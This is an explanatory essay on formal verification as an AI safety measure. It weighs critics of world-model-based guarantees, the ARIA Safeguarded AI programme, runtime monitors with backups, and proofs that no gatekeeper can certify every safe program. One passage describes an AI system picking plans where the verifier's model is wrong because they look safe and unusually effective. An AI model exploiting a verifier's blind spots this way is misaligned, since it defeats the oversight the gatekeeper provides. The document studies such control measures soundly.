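Andrew Dickson argues that nobody has adequate formal models of the processes that matter most. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

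Biology is harder to model than a landing. One of the framework's examples is a system that verifies that the risk of a given DNA sequence being used harmfully is below a limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating an entire human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He thinks a chatbot's effects may be even harder to model, because its answer could end up in a political speech or an email to anyone in the world.

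Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that with the three-part framework, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why.

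His objection is close to the one Smith made about program proofs in 1985, and its logic is sound. But moving a problem is worthwhile if that makes it easier to solve, which depends on the application.

### A model that is accurate without being exact

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, replies that critics ask for more precision than a guarantee needs. A model can state a limit on a quantity, such as that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, instead of an exact value. If the model allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, a proof about the model also holds for the real system.

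Suppose a controller reads the temperature of a tank once a minute and turns the heater on only if the reading is below 46 degrees. In the world model, the temperature rises by 1 to 3 degrees a minute with the heater on and never rises with it off. The tank then provably stays below 49 degrees, although nobody knows the exact rise. If the real rise is always 1.5 degrees, the controller turns the heater off at a lower temperature than necessary, but the proof still holds.

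The upper limit does have to be right. If a pump fails and the temperature rises by 5 degrees in a minute, the tank can reach almost 51 degrees. An engineer who allows for 10 degrees a minute has to turn the heater off at 40, and one who allows for a fire in the building cannot prove anything about the temperature. Ammann's reply therefore answers Dickson's demand for exact models. It answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection only where measurements can support the limits and the limits are narrow enough for a useful proof.

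Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no combination lets the virus into a cell, there is no need to simulate a body. She accepts that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies and that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The scheme would also cover only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could instead use a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

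A narrower guarantee is much easier to obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof is about comparing texts and requires no model of the body. Biologists then have to judge whether the list is complete.

For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that permits a whole range of actions without assigning probabilities to them. This can work for physical movement, but it would make a car slow down very often. The car that needed 37 metres to stop from 70 km/h takes about 3.3 seconds to stop. A person running at 3 metres a second covers about 10 metres in that time, so a car that allows for any such movement has to slow down whenever someone is within 10 metres of its path, which on many city streets would be almost all the time.

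The same approach fails for conversation. If the model allows readers to do anything after reading a chatbot's answer, it includes readers who go on to hurt someone, so the verifier would have to reject every answer. Ammann agrees that the framework is not promising for chatbots. She recommends it for areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, where the choices of many individuals average out. Even there, choices can fail to average out, for instance if a controller sends every household the same low price and they all start charging their cars at once.

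### When the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong and suggest including that uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in a million and the system makes one decision a second. The guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 99.6% over an hour but only 7.5% over 30 days. This is a good reason to follow another of their suggestions and run the system for a limited time, then verify it again before it continues.

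The value of ε also needs evidence, and a record of ordinary decisions may not provide it, because an AI system chooses its actions. Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in 1,000 and makes those plans look both safe and unusually effective. A system that compares 10,000 plans will consider about ten of these, and may pick one because it looks so effective. The error rate among the plans it carries out could then be far above 0.1%.

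A second safeguard is to monitor for signs that the model is wrong during operation, and to switch to a trusted backup if they appear. Hatfield-Dodds calls such monitoring an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of unconditional claims, but it does not apply to a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks whether the condition holds.

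The monitor has to detect the problem while the backup can still prevent the harm. In the tank, a monitor that reads the temperature once a minute may detect the 5-degree rise only after the tank has passed 50 degrees, but one that reads it every second could cut the power in time. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over during the next few steps. This design suits a heater or an aircraft, but it does not help once a laboratory has shipped a dangerous sequence or a reader has acted on bad advice.

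Dalrymple and colleagues give two further replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the verifier approves. An accurate model inside an AI system is also of little use to engineers who cannot read it.

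Their other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is correct, as the carmaker's written list of weather conditions showed. But the evidence for a world model also comes from observation and testing, so the guarantee has the same weakness they find in tests. A model can still extend the results of those tests. For example, engineers who have measured a heater and a tank separately can prove things about combinations of the two that nobody has tried.

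| Application | What the world model must describe | What a conservative model achieves | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a program | Permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities | Can cover every permitted input | Attacks outside the assumptions, such as on the hardware |
| Heating a tank | Limits on physical quantities | A useful proof, if the limits are narrow | Faults that break the limits |
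| Driving among pedestrians | How people and vehicles can move | A proof for a slow, cautious car | Sensors, and how people adapt to the car |
| Approving any DNA sequence | Every way a sequence could cause harm | At most, rules out some kinds of harm | Most of the biology |
| Answering questions in a chat | What readers will do with the answer | Nothing useful, since it rejects every answer | Almost everything |

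Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, a practical version of Fetzer's point about programs and physical machines. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. Signatures can identify software, but someone still has to inspect the hardware.

### Where the proposals stand in 2026

In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities for AI safety. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions. It adds that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. Critics of the framework were not alone in this view, since Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote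 the framework, helped plan the document, and Dalrymple contributed to it.

Many developers now train a different kind of world model, which sits inside an AI system and helps it predict and plan. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post from the University of York, explains why a model that predicts well may be inadequate for safety assurance. It learns which things occur together, while assurance often requires knowing what would happen if conditions changed. For example, drivers slow down in fog, so a model trained on their journeys might predict few serious crashes in fog, but that would be no evidence about a car that doesn't slow down. Zou adds that such models often leave out operating limits and safety assumptions. Yu (2026), in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, also warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone.

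The largest test of this framework is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Ammann now directs it. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

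The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's statement of aims from May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

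ARIA has also changed the programme's planned applications. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned second phase on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. The first projects on such systems will be completed, but cybersecurity now has priority. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and other teams to attack them.

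Cybersecurity suits formal methods because the proof is mainly about code that engineers can read. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the assumptions still matter, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

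ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not claim that modelling physical systems proved too hard. The decision is therefore not evidence for Dickson's view, but it postpones work that could have tested it. The page features one result outside cybersecurity. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified promising uses. These are useful early steps, but well short of a guarantee for a working supply chain.

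In her statement of aims, Ammann also agrees with much of what the critics say about where the difficulty lies. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the programme is funding ways for people to examine both. For scientific models of the climate or the economy, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Smith had proposed much the same change of wording for program proofs.

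### Limits on what can be proved

Even with a perfect world model, logic would impose another limit. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that can read a program's code, knows the rules exactly and has unlimited time. One rule is that the program must never perform a certain action. He proves that any system of checkable certificates that covers every program obeying this rule must also approve one that breaks it.

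The argument uses a result of Alan Turing's, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop:

1. Take any program A, and write a program B that first runs A and then performs the forbidden action.
2. B is safe exactly when A never stops.
3. Suppose every safe program had a certificate. One could then run A and search for B's certificate at the same time.
4. Either A would stop or the certificate would turn up, which would settle whether A stops. Turing showed that this is impossible in general.

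The result concerns programs that can run for ever. It places no such limit on proofs about a ReLU network and a box of inputs, because the network performs a fixed number of operations and a checker can settle the question by splitting it into cases, given enough time. Limiting the running time of a general program also makes the question decidable, though in the worst case the checker needs about as long as that limit. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle comes from specially constructed programs and is not typical.

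The two limits also differ in their consequences. Because a gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot prove safe, incompleteness excludes some useful programs but does not reduce safety. A false world model, however, may lead the gatekeeper to approve something dangerous.

A second result is less convincing. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) measures the complexity of a string of bits by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each string x records one input, the system's output and the policy the system should follow. He shows that, for a large enough n, a fixed proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". He concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity.

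The conclusion does not follow, because the obstacle may lie entirely in the second half of the statement, the claim about complexity. Suppose a string complies exactly when its last bit is 0. Half of all strings comply, and many of them are extremely complex. A verifier can certify that each one complies by checking its last bit, even though it cannot prove how complex the string is.
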